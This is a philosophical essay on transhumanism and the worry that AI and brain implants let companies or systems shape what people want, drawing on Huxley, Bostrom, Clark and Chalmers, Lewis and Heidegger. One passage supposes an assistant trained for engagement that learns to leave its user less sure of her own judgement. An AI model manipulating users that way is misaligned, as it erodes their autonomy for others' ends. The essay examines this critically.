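# Transhumanism and the Worry that AI Will Make People Objects of Manipulation

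## What transhumanists propose and what their critics fear

Transhumanism is the view that people may use technology to exceed the limits of human biology, and should be free to do so. Its supporters want longer lives, better memories, quicker thought and steadier moods, and many of them see artificial intelligence (AI) as one way to achieve these. Critics object on several grounds, including religion and fairness. The objection at issue here is that technology that extends a person's powers may also let whoever runs it shape what that person wants and does.

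A woman who runs a small business might rely all day on an AI assistant that stores what she tells it, drafts her letters, ranks job applicants, and suggests what to do about her sister. Suppose a company offers her a faster link to the assistant through an implanted brain–computer interface, a device that connects the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals into it. She would no longer need to type or speak, and the replies would reach her almost as thoughts. A transhumanist would expect the implant to help her remember more and think faster, while a critic would worry that the company could steer her more easily because she would no longer have to read a suggestion before acting on it. They could agree on every detail of the engineering and still disagree about whether she should accept the offer.

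The woman's implant would be an enhancement, meaning an intervention that raises a capacity above what the person would otherwise have. Restoring a deaf person's hearing with an implant is treatment, whereas letting someone hear what bats hear would be enhancement. The woman's implant would also be a step towards merging, which means joining a person's thinking to machines so closely that the two work as one system. People might merge through implants, constant use of machines, or copying the mind to a computer, so the woman may have started to merge before any surgery.

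### The word and the movement

The British evolutionary biologist Julian Huxley wrote the word "transhumanism" in a private note on 11 February 1951, as a name for "the religion of the future". Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, reproduces the note and corrects the many histories that date the coinage to 1927 or 1957. Huxley first used the word in public in April 1951, in a lecture in Washington. But Dard and Moatti (2016), in *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme*, found it in a 1939 lecture by the French engineer Jean Coutrot, a friend of Huxley's brother, the novelist Aldous. Nobody knows whether the word passed from Coutrot's circle to Huxley's.

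Transhumanism reached a wide audience in 1957 through Huxley's essay *Transhumanism* (reprinted 2015). Huxley argued that most people develop only a small fraction of their mental and spiritual capacity, and compared humanity to a man suddenly made managing director of evolution who cannot refuse the job. He wanted "man remaining man, but transcending himself", and proposed to achieve this through handsome towns, education, a check on population growth and "techniques of spiritual development". The essay does not mention implants or computers.

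Dunér's archival work shows that Huxley was a eugenicist who hoped to improve the human stock by influencing who has children. In 1936 he complained that the public rejected artificial insemination out of "vague but powerful feelings", and called for a new attitude, as potent as the old religious one, to replace them. In 1944 he wrote that people in the mass do not follow pure reason. So the man who popularised the word "transhumanism" already thought that surpassing human limits would mean changing what people want, partly through emotion. This doesn't implicate everyone who used the word later, but it does make the worry about shaping people about as old as the word itself.

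Proposals to add machines to the human body came with the space race. In *Cyborgs and Space* (1960), Manfred Clynes, an engineer, and Nathan Kline, a specialist in psychiatric drugs, proposed altering astronauts because human bodies cannot survive outside the Earth's atmosphere. They compared an astronaut who takes a bubble of air into space to a fish that brings a little water along to live on land. Their word "cyborg", short for "cybernetic organism", meant a body with added devices that regulate it without the wearer's attention. In one of their examples, a sensor measures blood pressure, a controller compares the reading with a reference value suited to conditions in space, and the system adjusts the dose of a drug according to the difference. Part of this system already existed. Researchers had implanted a slow-release capsule under the skin of rats, and the available models could deliver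 0.01 millilitres a day for 200 days.

Clynes and Kline presented this as a gain in freedom. An astronaut who must keep checking and adjusting equipment merely to stay alive "becomes a slave to the machine", they wrote, whereas automatic regulation would leave him free to explore, create, think and feel. But someone has to choose the reference value. Physiologists can do this for blood pressure, but the choice is more awkward for the mind, as Clynes and Kline found. They expected that a long voyage might bring on a psychotic episode, and noted that psychotic patients often deny that anything is wrong and may refuse medicine. They therefore recommended that a crewmate, or controllers on Earth, be able to trigger the drug remotely. They also mentioned that they were developing a preparation to make people easier to hypnotise. The override is defensible, since a psychotic pilot could kill a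 crew, but it means that the device that relieves the astronaut of chores also lets someone on Earth change his state of mind while he objects.

An organised movement formed about thirty years later, largely in California. According to Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy Magazine* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. The institute's conferences and e-mail list brought together people who had been pursuing life extension, space settlement or cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) in separate groups. More, a philosopher, had meanwhile written his own definition of transhumanism. He recalls in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* that he coined the term independently in 1990, and that Huxley's use of it came to light only years afterwards. Huxley had meant that man would remain man,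 but More wanted intelligent life to evolve "beyond its currently human form and human limitations" through science and technology, so that people might become something no longer human.

In 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to rid the movement of its reputation as a cult. In an e-mail headed *Transhumanist Declaration*, Bostrom (1998) offered a one-line version for use in conversation: "we can and should use technology to overcome our biological limitations". The declaration itself, *The Transhumanist Declaration* by Baily, Sandberg and colleagues (1998), has since been revised. In the version adopted in 2009 by Humanity+, the association's successor, the signatories favour giving people "wide personal choice over how they enable their lives", but warn that misuse carries serious risks and that some of the bad outcomes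 would be subtle.

Transhumanists disagree about politics. The early Extropians leaned libertarian, while the sociologist James Hughes argued in 2004 for a state that tests the technologies for safety and makes them available to everyone. Both camps value personal choice. A rule that lets the businesswoman decide about the implant protects her well enough if the wish to have it is her own, but if months of suggestions from the assistant produced that wish, the rule protects whoever shaped the suggestions.

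Posthumanism, unlike transhumanism, is a family of views that question the special standing of the human being. Ferrando (2013), in *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, Antihumanism, Metahumanism, and New Materialisms*, complains that "posthuman" has become an umbrella term for separate movements, which confuses experts and non-experts alike. When More writes of posthumans, he means future beings who do not age or fall ill and who think far better than people do now. Farman (2022), in *Transhumanism*, traces the academic branches of posthumanism to a quarrel with humanism, whose picture of the rational, self-determining human had served to exclude women and colonised peoples and to excuse the plunder of nature. Writers in these branches describe the human being as a product of many forces that it cannot master. Other posthumanists expect hybrids or successors to replace humans. Their view overlaps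 with transhumanism, because some transhumanists also forecast machine intelligence that makes humans obsolete.

Transhumanists promise the individual more control, while an academic posthumanist may doubt that the individual was ever in control. That doubt makes it harder to say what a manipulator takes away.

### Ways of influencing a person

That requires some terms, which a family quarrel can illustrate. A woman and her brother have inherited their mother's house. She lives in it, but he wants to sell it.

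A preference is a person's ranking of options, which guides choice and can change. A homeowner might prefer keeping her house to selling it, and selling it to taking in lodgers. Autonomy means governing one's life by one's own reasons and values. The homeowner exercises it when she weighs the cost of the roof against her wish that her children grow up where she did, and decides to stay.

Her brother can try to get her to sign in several ways. He can show her a surveyor's report on the roof, which she can check and dispute. This is rational persuasion, which works by offering reasons the target can assess. He can threaten to tell her employer about an old conviction unless she signs. This is coercion, which uses force or threats to leave the target no acceptable alternative. Or he can raise the subject only on evenings when she is exhausted and missing their mother, because he knows she will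 agree to almost anything then. Most people would call this manipulation. Philosophers usually treat manipulation as influence that falls between rational persuasion and coercion, but they dispute its exact definition, including whether a manipulator must intend the effect.

Two further terms cover cases in which nobody puts pressure on her. A preference shift is a change in what a person wants that results from contact with a system, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, she might install a property app out of curiosity, browse it for months, and find that she now wants a flat in town. Domination is being subject to another's power to interfere at will, even if that power is never used. She would live under domination if her brother owned the whole house and could put her out whenever he liked, but never did. She might well become careful about what she said at dinner.

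### Three separate worries

People who say that AI will turn human beings into objects of manipulation may have any of three things in mind.

One fear is that some people will use AI to manipulate others. The company behind the implant might adjust the assistant's advice to suit its advertisers, or because a government ordered it to. Critical Posthumanism, an online reference site, asks whose version of enhancement is being put into practice and in whose interest. It accuses transhumanists of avoiding the question by talking about individual choice. The accusation is only partly fair, because Baily and colleagues list misuse among the serious risks. But their warning is general, and it leaves open who would control the technology and who could take that control away.

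A separate worry is that AI systems will manipulate people without anyone intending it. More allows that powerful technologies could do harm "intentionally or unintentionally", and could "more subtly undermine our lives". Suppose engineers train the assistant to bring customers back as often as possible, and the businesswoman happens to come back more often when its advice leaves her a little less sure of her own judgement. Training would then favour that advice, although no engineer chose it and perhaps none has noticed it. A law against malicious operators would not prevent this, because nobody involved is acting maliciously.

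The remaining worry is that people will come to see themselves as things to be optimised. Even with an honest company and an assistant that never misleads her, the businesswoman may begin to log her sleep, moods and output, and to treat a slow afternoon with her daughter as a fault in the schedule, though nobody has manipulated her. The bioethicist Leon Kass, whose views Bostrom's history summarises, had a similar fear that trying to master human nature would dehumanise people by wearing away the meaning of such things as work, eating and the cycle of life. Critical Posthumanism makes the related point that transhumanists cast humanity as both the agent and the object of enhancement. Many transhumanists would accept that description and see no harm in it. Max More calls human nature "just one point along an evolutionary pathway", to which nobody owes allegiance.

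Evidence for one of these worries may do little to support another. An experiment in which a chatbot changes voters' minds on instruction is good evidence that people can use AI to influence each other. It is much weaker evidence about what an assistant does when nobody has told it which side to take, and almost no evidence about how users see themselves. But the worries can reinforce one another. For example, someone who already thinks of her life as a set of scores to raise has less reason to ask who chose the scores.

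For *To Be a Machine* (2017), the journalist Mark O'Connell spent time with leading transhumanists. He described transhumanism as a liberation movement that seeks total emancipation from biology, then offered an opposite reading, on which the apparent liberation would be "a final and total enslavement to technology". Clynes and Kline had used the same image for the opposite case, the astronaut without implants. O'Connell's version has force, but it doesn't specify who or what the master would be. It might be the company, a system that nobody steers, or the user's own habit of self-improvement, and these call for different defences. One reply to the claim that the enslavement would be "total" is that nobody is free of every dependence to begin with, so merging with technology exchanges one kind for another.

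That reply is the middle of three positions. Advocates of merging say it widens what people can do and be. Opponents say it makes people into material for others to shape. People who hold the middle position want to compare the old dependence with the new, case by case. The three positions differ on five points: what manipulation is, how AI systems could change preferences, how much they actually change them, when a changed preference is still a person's own, and whether safeguards can work.

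## The case for merging humans with technology

People who favour merging make five arguments, and a reader could accept any one of them while rejecting the rest. Three support enhancement of every kind, including both pills and implants. The other two concern machines in particular. One is that people already think with machines, and the other is that people who refuse to merge with them will fall behind.

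### Biological limits as costs

David Pearce sums up the aims of transhumanism as three "supers": superlongevity, superintelligence and superhappiness. The reasoning is that ageing, slow thinking and low moods make lives worse, and people who can safely remove such harms have a reason to do so. That reason applies whether a harm comes from a government or from natural selection, just as it applied to smallpox even though the disease was natural.

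Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) applied this reasoning to dignity. Kass feared that such redesign would dehumanise people. Bostrom replied that "dignity" can mean either the moral status every person has or a kind of excellence that people have in varying degrees, and that a posthuman could have both. He also argued that people are right to refuse some of what nature gives them, such as malaria and dementia.

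Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) is an awkward case for this argument because it depicts a state that keeps its citizens docile with conditioning and a pleasant drug. If superhappiness leaves people unable to feel aggrieved, they are unlikely to resist whoever supplies it. Bostrom answered that the novel describes a state crippling its citizens' minds, the opposite of enhancement. Pearce, in response, wants to raise the whole range of human moods while keeping the ups and downs within it. Even someone whose worst days felt like other people's best would then feel worse about a bad bargain than a good one.

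Pearce's answer only partly works, because discontent protects people only when it is strong enough to make them act, and whoever designs the range of feeling decides how strong it gets. Clynes and Kline's drug pump needed someone to choose a reference value for blood pressure, and Pearce's scheme needs someone to choose one for discontent. Bostrom's reply defends what transhumanists intend, but it doesn't predict what a company or a government would do with the same technology.

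### A right to change one's own body

In 1993 Max More used the phrase "morphological freedom" for the ability to alter one's bodily form at will, by surgery, genetic engineering or copying the mind to a computer. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist trained in computational neuroscience, argued in 2001 that people have a right to it. He started from two rights most people already accept, the right to live and the right to seek happiness. He reasoned that these require freedom to act, and that people can't act freely unless they control their own bodies. Since the lives people want sometimes require a different body, the right to control their bodies includes the right to modify them. In his view this right also covers the mind, because the brain is part of the body.

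Sandberg meant a right against interference. Others may not stop the businesswoman from getting an implant or force one on her, but they do not have to provide one. He stressed the protection against force because a society that did not recognise it could order disabled people to let doctors "fix" them.

A right not to be forced to have an implant does little to protect people from pressure to get one. Someone whose competitors all have implants may lose clients by refusing. In *AI as IA*, a survey of the ethics of using AI to augment the intellect, Erler and Müller (2025) describe a milder version that already exists. Some Chinese schools have tried out headbands that monitor pupils' attention by reading the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Erler and Müller suggest that requiring staff to wear such a device might be no worse than requiring them to attend training, whereas compulsory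 surgery could infringe the right to bodily integrity. A transhumanist can add that literacy and telephones also put pressure on people who did without them, and that a ban on implants would protect people who don't want them by denying them to everyone else.

That seems a fair reply about pressure, but what the woman agrees to is a harder problem. A tattoo stays roughly as it was when she chose it, but an implant that runs software can change with every update. Erler and Müller cite surveys which found that more than 90% of internet users accept terms of service they haven't read. If she treated the implant's terms the same way, her freedom to alter her own mind would soon let the company alter it without her informed consent. Sandberg's right could cover this if every significant change needed fresh consent, but that rule is much more demanding than leaving people alone.

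### Thinking with tools

According to the argument from continuity, merging with technology would be nothing new. The best-known source of this argument is *The Extended Mind*, a 1998 philosophy paper by Clark and Chalmers. The paper describes a person judging whether shapes on a screen will fit into sockets, as in the computer game Tetris. She can turn a shape in her head or press a button that turns it on the screen. One day she might have a neural implant that turns it as fast as the button does. A quarter turn in Tetris takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head and about 300 with the button, including the time needed to select the button.

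Most people would count the implant's work as part of her thinking. The button does the same job, and the only obvious difference is that it is outside her skull. Clark and Chalmers say this difference can't settle the matter, because whether the mind stops at the skull is the question in dispute. They propose that if a process would count as thinking inside the head, it also counts as thinking outside it.

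Clark and Chalmers then extend the claim from processes to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. When he hears about the exhibition, he looks up the address in the notebook and goes. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as her memory guides hers. The risk that Otto might lose his notebook does not undermine this, since Inga might get drunk or a surgeon might tamper with her brain. Otto's slower access does not undermine it either, since a person whose biological memory had a poor connection to the rest of her brain would still have beliefs.

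Four features make Otto's case convincing:

- He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he finds.
- He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

Clark and Chalmers regard the last as arguable, because people may acquire some beliefs without ever endorsing them.

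The businesswoman's assistant has the first two features, but whether it has the third is harder to say. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out that Otto does not fact-check his notebook, whereas a sensible person does check a language model, which tends to express high confidence whether or not it is right. They conclude that people who use such a model well are consulting it, and that it has not become part of their minds. Clark is more hopeful. According to Margondai and colleagues, he and two co-authors argued in 2025 that models that look up stored documents before answering resemble the arrangement his thesis describes.

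Both views can be right about different parts of the same product, because the argument from continuity applies much better to the assistant's memory than to its advice. The assistant does what Otto's notebook does when it retrieves a supplier's address that the woman dictated last year. But when it composes advice about her sister, it gives her something she has never endorsed, and the fourth feature is also missing.

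The philosopher Brie Gertler objects that the reasoning has an implausible consequence. If a device stored Otto's beliefs and desires and operated a robot accordingly, the robot's doings would count as Otto's actions, even while he lay in bed. Gertler would rather deny that stored beliefs belong to the mind at all, in Inga's case as well as Otto's. Clark and Chalmers considered that position and rejected it because it reduces a person to whatever is passing through her head at the moment. Gertler's example is less fanciful now that AI agents send letters and place orders for their owners, and few owners would accept that they had personally done everything an agent did overnight.

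Even if the argument succeeds, it only partly helps the case for merging. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe information that someone else had slipped into his notebook, and leave the question open. They also suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes matter as much morally as interfering with the person. So the more fully the assistant counts as part of the woman's mind, the more serious it is for a company to alter it without telling her.

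### The reversal test

Some opposition to enhancement may come from a preference for whatever already exists. Psychologists have plenty of evidence for this preference. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites a survey of Californian electricity customers, some with a reliable supply and some with an unreliable one. The researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of the customers with a reliable supply chose to keep what they had, and fewer than 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable service. Among those with the unreliable service, 58% chose to keep it, and fewer than 6% chose the reliable one. It is hard to believe that most people in both groups already had, by chance, the service that suited them.

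Bostrom and Ord designed their test to detect this bias in arguments about ethics. Suppose doctors could raise everyone's intelligence a little, safely and cheaply, and a critic says the results would be bad overall because people would grow bored or invent worse weapons. The test first asks the critic whether it would be good to lower everyone's intelligence a little. Almost nobody thinks so. A critic who says no must believe that human intelligence is at a local optimum, a point from which a small move either way makes things worse. Most points on a scale are not like that, so it would be a coincidence if humanity were at one. If the critic can't explain the coincidence, Bostrom and Ord suspect bias.

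A critic might argue that evolution has already found the best value for a human trait. Bostrom and Ord accept this for the size of the heart relative to the body, but not for intelligence. Large brains used to require scarce food and make childbirth more dangerous, but both problems have lessened. Evolution also selects for offspring, not happiness. A critic might instead point to the effort of change, such as rewriting the school curriculum, but society would make that effort once and benefit permanently. Bostrom and Ord answer the complaint that nobody can foresee the results by noting that a tribe of early hominids debating whether to become as clever as modern humans could not have foreseen music or poetry either.

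They also have a stronger version, the double reversal test. In it, a poison enters the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. A safe gene therapy can permanently raise intelligence by just enough to make up for the loss, and nearly everyone would agree to use it. Years later the poison begins to clear. People's brains will recover, and because the therapy is permanent, they will end up cleverer than before the poisoning. If they should not add more poison to the water to prevent this, then the cleverer state is better than the present one, and it is hard to see why people should need to be poisoned before they move to it.

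The test does not favour every change. Making everyone four inches taller, for example, would not be worth the cost of new clothes and doorways. The test is also less conclusive for very large changes, because a wider stretch of the scale is more likely to contain an optimum. That limits its use for merging, which most people consider a large change.

The test has a more serious gap. The implant would improve the businesswoman's memory and thinking, but it might also increase the company's influence over what she wants. The test challenges anyone who objects to the improvement. A critic who objects to the influence can pass it easily by saying that companies already have too much influence and that less would be better. Bostrom and Ord accept that the philosopher Michael Sandel's view may pass in the same way, because he thinks parents should control their children's traits less than they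 do now. An advocate of merging can still reply that the two effects are separate, and that the critic should demand an implant that improves her memory without giving the company influence over her.

### Keeping pace with AI

Technology executives make the remaining argument. They say that AI will surpass people in most kinds of thinking, and that people who can't follow what the machines are doing will lose their say over the future. Since nobody is going to stop the machines, they argue, people should join them. According to Erler and Müller's summary, Elon Musk wants brain–computer interfaces for the same reason. He thinks humans will become obsolete unless they radically augment themselves by merging with AI. Musk co-founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016.

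Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued for merging in a 2017 essay called "The Merge". He thought that humanity could either become a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence or work out how to merge with it successfully. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and is then no longer needed. Altman called merging probably the best-case scenario, and thought it might happen through electrodes or just through close friendship with a chatbot. He also believed that it had already begun. "Our phones control us and tell us what to do when," he wrote, in a passage that McGill (2025) quotes with admiration in *The Merge*. Altman added that social media feeds determine how people feel. He offers this as evidence that merging is under way, but a critic could quote the same passage as evidence that merging means being controlled.

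In June 2025 Altman published "The Gentle Singularity", which declared that "the takeoff has started" and predicted that some people would choose to "plug in" while many others lived much as before. This prediction makes merging sound more like an option than a condition of survival. Zvi's *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* quotes the essay at length and disputes its assurance that things will probably turn out fine. On 15 January 2026 OpenAI led an investment in Merge Labs, Altman's brain–computer interface company. *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026), a hostile commentary, treats the investment as the commercial purpose behind Altman's prophecy. The investment gives Altman an interest in people believing the argument for merging, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

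Musk's statements are harder to reconcile. In June 2025, while presenting Neuralink's progress, he said that a person's output averages less than one bit per second over a day and that implants could raise it by many orders of magnitude. On 5 October 2026 he posted on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took him to mean that machines should replace humanity. One flippant sentence is weak evidence of a settled view, but Musk was describing a kind of success with the word "bootloader", which Altman had used for the fate that merging was supposed to prevent.

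Some supporters have no implant company to promote. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that strict limits on the technology would require surveillance and coercion on an unprecedented scale. It expects that governments will probably not impose such limits for now, and that people could then hardly keep a grasp on the world without merging with machines more quickly. This version of the argument is better because it compares merging with an alternative. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We’re Not Ready For* (2026) notes that writers on the subject usually describe merging as both a contest and fate. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, since nobody would need persuading if merging were inevitable. If people do have a choice, advocates have to show that the alternatives are worse.

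Advocates of merging also have to show that it would let people keep up with AI. Musk's case assumes that the mind and the machine are both fast and that only the connection between them is slow. But the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister found that the mind itself is slow. A very good typist produces about ten characters a second, and because English is predictable, each character carries only about one bit of information, which makes the rate about ten bits a second. Zheng and Meister estimated similar rates for many other activities, including movement and feats of memory. Musk's figure is lower because it includes the hours when a person isn't typing or talking. The senses, by contrast, take in about a billion bits a second.

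The figure of ten bits a second counts only what changes the outcome of a task. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key harder doesn't, because the text is the same. On this measure, a better implant could make typing by thought more reliable, but its user would still convey about as much as she could in a phone call. *The Case for High-Data-Rate BCIs*, from the implant maker Paradromics, replies that this conclusion depends on whether the figure captures everything that matters. The company has a stake in the answer, but it also has a point. A paralysed patient who can't make a phone call gains a great deal from an accurate implant, even one that never exceeds ten bits a second. That is a good reason to treat such patients, but it does little to show that healthy people need implants to keep pace with AI.

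An advocate could say that the machine's thinking need not pass through the slow human part. The woman would supply direction at ten bits a second, and the rest of the merged system would do the work. But she already has that in an assistant that works faster than she can follow. To be more than that, the merged system would have to do some of her deciding or wanting for her.

In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider asks whether a woman who enhanced her brain with chips would still be the same person. Schneider argues that the answer depends on what a person is, which nobody has settled. If the woman is her living brain, replacing enough of it with chips would kill her, and someone else would take her place. If she is the continuity of her memories and character, a drastic enhancement might break it. Many transhumanists say instead that she is a pattern of information,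 which could survive a change of material. But a computer could run two copies of the pattern, and they could not both be her. Schneider adds that nobody knows whether chips can support consciousness.

Bostrom and Ord answer part of this. Children's minds change enormously as they grow up, and nobody thinks this is bad for them, so adults might go on growing in a similar way. That is persuasive for gradual change in a living brain, but much less so for uploading, which leaves no brain to grow. Schneider's doubt most weakens the argument from keeping pace, because that argument depends on people surviving the merger. If the merged being is somebody else, humanity has supplied some of its successors' parts without keeping up with them.

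### Agar's objection and Hughes's reply

Nicholas Agar, a bioethicist, thinks that people should not want to become posthuman even if they would survive the change. In *Humanity's End* (2010) he defended what he called species-relativism, the view that people's values depend on what kind of creature they are, so they have no reason to want experiences and capacities that would turn them into another kind. He had earlier compared posthumans with dogs. Dogs have a far better sense of smell than people, yet nobody thinks that people should therefore adopt any of a dog's values, and Agar saw no reason to treat a posthuman's better intellect differently.

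*Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank sympathetic to transhumanism, includes Bostrom's reply. He agreed that a thing is not valuable merely because some possible posthuman would value it, since posthumans could be mistaken too. But he argued that a thing's value can depend on human dispositions even if humans cannot yet experience it. A man deaf from birth may be disposed to love music, although he can't know this until a surgical implant gives him hearing. The argument holds as long as he had that disposition before the surgery. If the implant also instilled the love of music, his enjoyment afterwards would be poor evidence that the operation suited the man he had been.

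Agar also had the political worry that radically enhanced beings would come to see their interests as separate from everyone else's. Their abilities would be so far beyond ordinary understanding that, even if they meant well, they would threaten other people's autonomy, and ordinary people would live under their domination.

James Hughes was one of the four transhumanists whom Agar set out to refute in his book. After fifteen years of arguing with Agar, Hughes (2026) concedes in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* that the danger is real, but says that Agar blamed the wrong beings for it. Agar's argument depended on a sharp break between humans and whatever comes next. Hughes finds none in the history of enhancement, which runs from fire and spectacles to cochlear implants and antidepressants without producing a separate species. A woman who receives a neural prosthesis for dementia,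 and later a gene therapy that slows her ageing, is still someone's daughter, and she still votes, pays taxes and grieves. Enhanced people also arrive one at a time, through medical systems that a democracy can regulate and pay for.

Superintelligent machines differ on all these counts, according to Hughes. They are arriving all at once, their makers build them for profit, and even the makers don't understand them. Machines could have a far wider range of minds than evolution has produced among mammals, so their interests may have nothing in common with human ones. Hughes proposes admitting such minds to the moral community cautiously, as they earn trust, rather than excluding them permanently. He keeps transhumanism's hopes for human beings but rejects the idea that people should welcome machines as their successors.

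Hughes's reply is convincing about the woman with dementia. Its implications for the businesswoman are less clear, because her implant would connect her to the kind of mind he wants to keep at a distance. His distinction between an enhanced human and an alien machine is hard to apply when the enhancement is a link to the machine. Hughes also calls billionaires today's hostile posthumans, and singles out Musk, whose company makes implants. By his own reasoning, then, the kind of merging that Musk and Altman propose looks closer to what he fears than to the enhancement he defends. He could answer that a democracy should control the device, but it would also have to control the assistant the device connects to.

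### Whether a more capable mind is harder to fool

Transhumanists answer the charge that merging with technology exposes people to manipulation by arguing that a more capable mind is harder to fool. A person who remembers every earlier promise, spots a bad inference at once and knows when she is too tired to think should be hard to manipulate. Erler and Müller describe a proposal for an adviser that monitors a person's body and brain and warns her when fatigue may be impairing her judgement. Another proposed adviser would question its user as Socrates did, to help her reason better for herself instead of giving her a verdict. Either could help a homeowner whose brother raises the sale of the house only on evenings when she is exhausted.

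The answer holds in general only if the added capability is of the right kind, because knowledge and intelligence don't protect people from every trick. One study that Bostrom and Ord cite asked patients and physicians to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Their preferences varied markedly depending on whether the researchers described the likely outcomes as rates of death or rates of survival, although the two descriptions carry the same information, as the physicians presumably knew. Bostrom and Ord use such findings to argue that opponents of enhancement may be biased, but the findings also show that wording alone can influence even experts.

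Her capability would also have to grow faster than the manipulator's. If the same advances that improve the woman's memory also improve the company's ability to predict what will sway her, she could become much cleverer and still be easier to fool. And she would have to be able to use the extra capability against the company. Erler and Müller note that a seller could program an AI adviser to steer users towards choices that favour the seller or its business partners. A fatigue warning protects the homeowner from her brother because he doesn't control the device and so can't silence it on the evenings that suit him.

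Finally, she would have to keep checking what the system tells her. Margondai and colleagues list manipulation through the device among the risks of AI that extends a person's thinking, along with dependency and the loss of unaided skill. Checking is slow because the mind handles only about ten bits a second, and a faster link would give her more to check but no more time to check it. In the extended mind argument, Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind partly because he trusts it without checking. By that standard, the woman has a useful tool but has not fully merged with it as long as she keeps checking the assistant. Stopping might complete the merger, but her own judgement would no longer protect her from manipulation by whoever controls the assistant.

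## The case that people become material to be shaped

The critics of transhumanism have little in common. Some are Christians, some blame capitalism, and the German philosopher Martin Heidegger blamed a way of seeing that he thought was older than modern machines. Yet their objections overlap enough to yield a shared argument:

1. Technology that acts on the mind makes the mind something that people can engineer.
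2. Some people hold this technology and use it on others.
3. The people who hold it pursue efficiency, profit or power.
4. So most people become objects of other people's designs.

In the businesswoman's case, the technology is the implant, and the company that holds it wants her to spend. The company would end up having designed her wishes. None of the critics puts the argument in quite this form, and some of them reject one of its premises. The argument also has a gap, because people could have the means to reshape minds and never use them, or try and fail.

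### Power over nature as power over people

The best-known version of this argument is in *The Abolition of Man*, a set of lectures from 1943 by the British literary scholar and Christian writer C. S. Lewis. Lewis asked who gains power when people speak of "Man's conquest of Nature", and took the aeroplane, the radio and contraception as examples. The people who own or sell aeroplanes can refuse to carry even those who can pay. The radio also makes its listeners targets for propaganda. People who use contraception for selective breeding exercise power over their descendants, who have no say. Lewis concluded that humanity's power over nature is really a power that some people hold over others, "with Nature as its instrument".

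He was not complaining about abuse, which better morals might cure. He also did not think public ownership would solve the problem, because it would give a government power over its people, or a majority power over a minority.

Lewis also argued that each generation shapes the next and resists the influence of the last. If one generation learned to make its descendants exactly as it pleased, they would be weaker than their ancestors, however good their machines, because their makers would have already decided how those descendants would use them. Only a few members of that generation would do the shaping, so Lewis foresaw the rule of "a few hundreds of men over billions upon billions".

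Parents and teachers have always tried to shape children, but Lewis expected the future to differ in two ways. First, the planners he feared, whom he called Conditioners, would have a technique that nobody could resist. Earlier plans had mostly failed. John Locke, for example, wanted children to have leaky shoes and no turn for poetry, and Lewis was thankful that real mothers and children had been too obstinate for such schemes. Second, the Conditioners would treat morality as one more thing to manufacture, whereas the old teachers were themselves bound by the morality they taught. Lewis called this morality the Tao, a Chinese word for "the way", and believed that it was common to the great civilisations.

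The Conditioners can't consult their sense of duty about whether people should go on having one, because that is what they are deciding. Lewis thought they would have no motives left except their impulses, which come from heredity, digestion and the weather. A few people would then control everyone else, and nature would control those few through their whims. Lewis called their subjects artefacts, even though they might be perfectly happy.

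*The Invention of Man* (Jordan 2008), a transhumanist reply to Lewis, argues that a Conditioner who follows his strongest impulse has not stepped outside all values, because how strongly he feels an impulse already depends on his motives. Jordan also complains that Lewis gave no evidence for the Tao. Lewis did collect similar precepts from Egypt, China, Scandinavia and elsewhere, though he denied that their agreement could prove them.

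Jordan's point about motive is right, but it does little to answer Lewis, because the Conditioners' subjects would be no freer if the Conditioners had values. Lewis's case is more vulnerable where it assumes that the technique would be irresistible and that later generations could not undo the work. Those assumptions suit inherited genetic changes better than implants, since the businesswoman's daughter could decline an implant. But if an AI assistant had taught her to read and answered her questions from the age of four, whoever trained it would have helped shape the tastes behind that decision.

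### Seeing people as stock

Lewis assumed that somebody would be in charge. Heidegger was less sure in *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954). Once engineers dam the Rhine for a power station, he wrote, the river counts as a supply of water power. Even as scenery, it is there for the holiday industry to show to tour groups. Heidegger called things seen in this way "standing-reserve", meaning stock available to order. He called this way of seeing "Enframing" (*Gestell*) and held that it is the essence of modern technology, though it is not itself a machine.

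People can come to look like stock too. Heidegger pointed to ordinary talk of "human resources" and of a clinic's supply of patients. His best example is a forester who walks the same paths as his grandfather. The timber industry now directs his work, whether he knows it or not, because paper-makers need cellulose. The paper goes to newspapers and magazines, which get the public to swallow what they print, so that a particular set of opinions "becomes available on demand". Heidegger was writing about the press, but an advertiser might hope to buy much the same influence over opinion from the company behind the implant.

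Heidegger did not think that people ever become merely stock, because they also do the ordering. He feared they might lose the ability to see anything, including themselves, as something other than stock. He didn't blame the machines, and he thought it equally foolish to push on with technology blindly and to curse it as the devil's work. In *The Turning* (1962), he added that technology only seems to be a means in human hands, and that people have been drawn into its service. If so, it is shallow to assume that some people hold the means. The company's owners are caught up in the same way of seeing as its customers, and new owners would be too.

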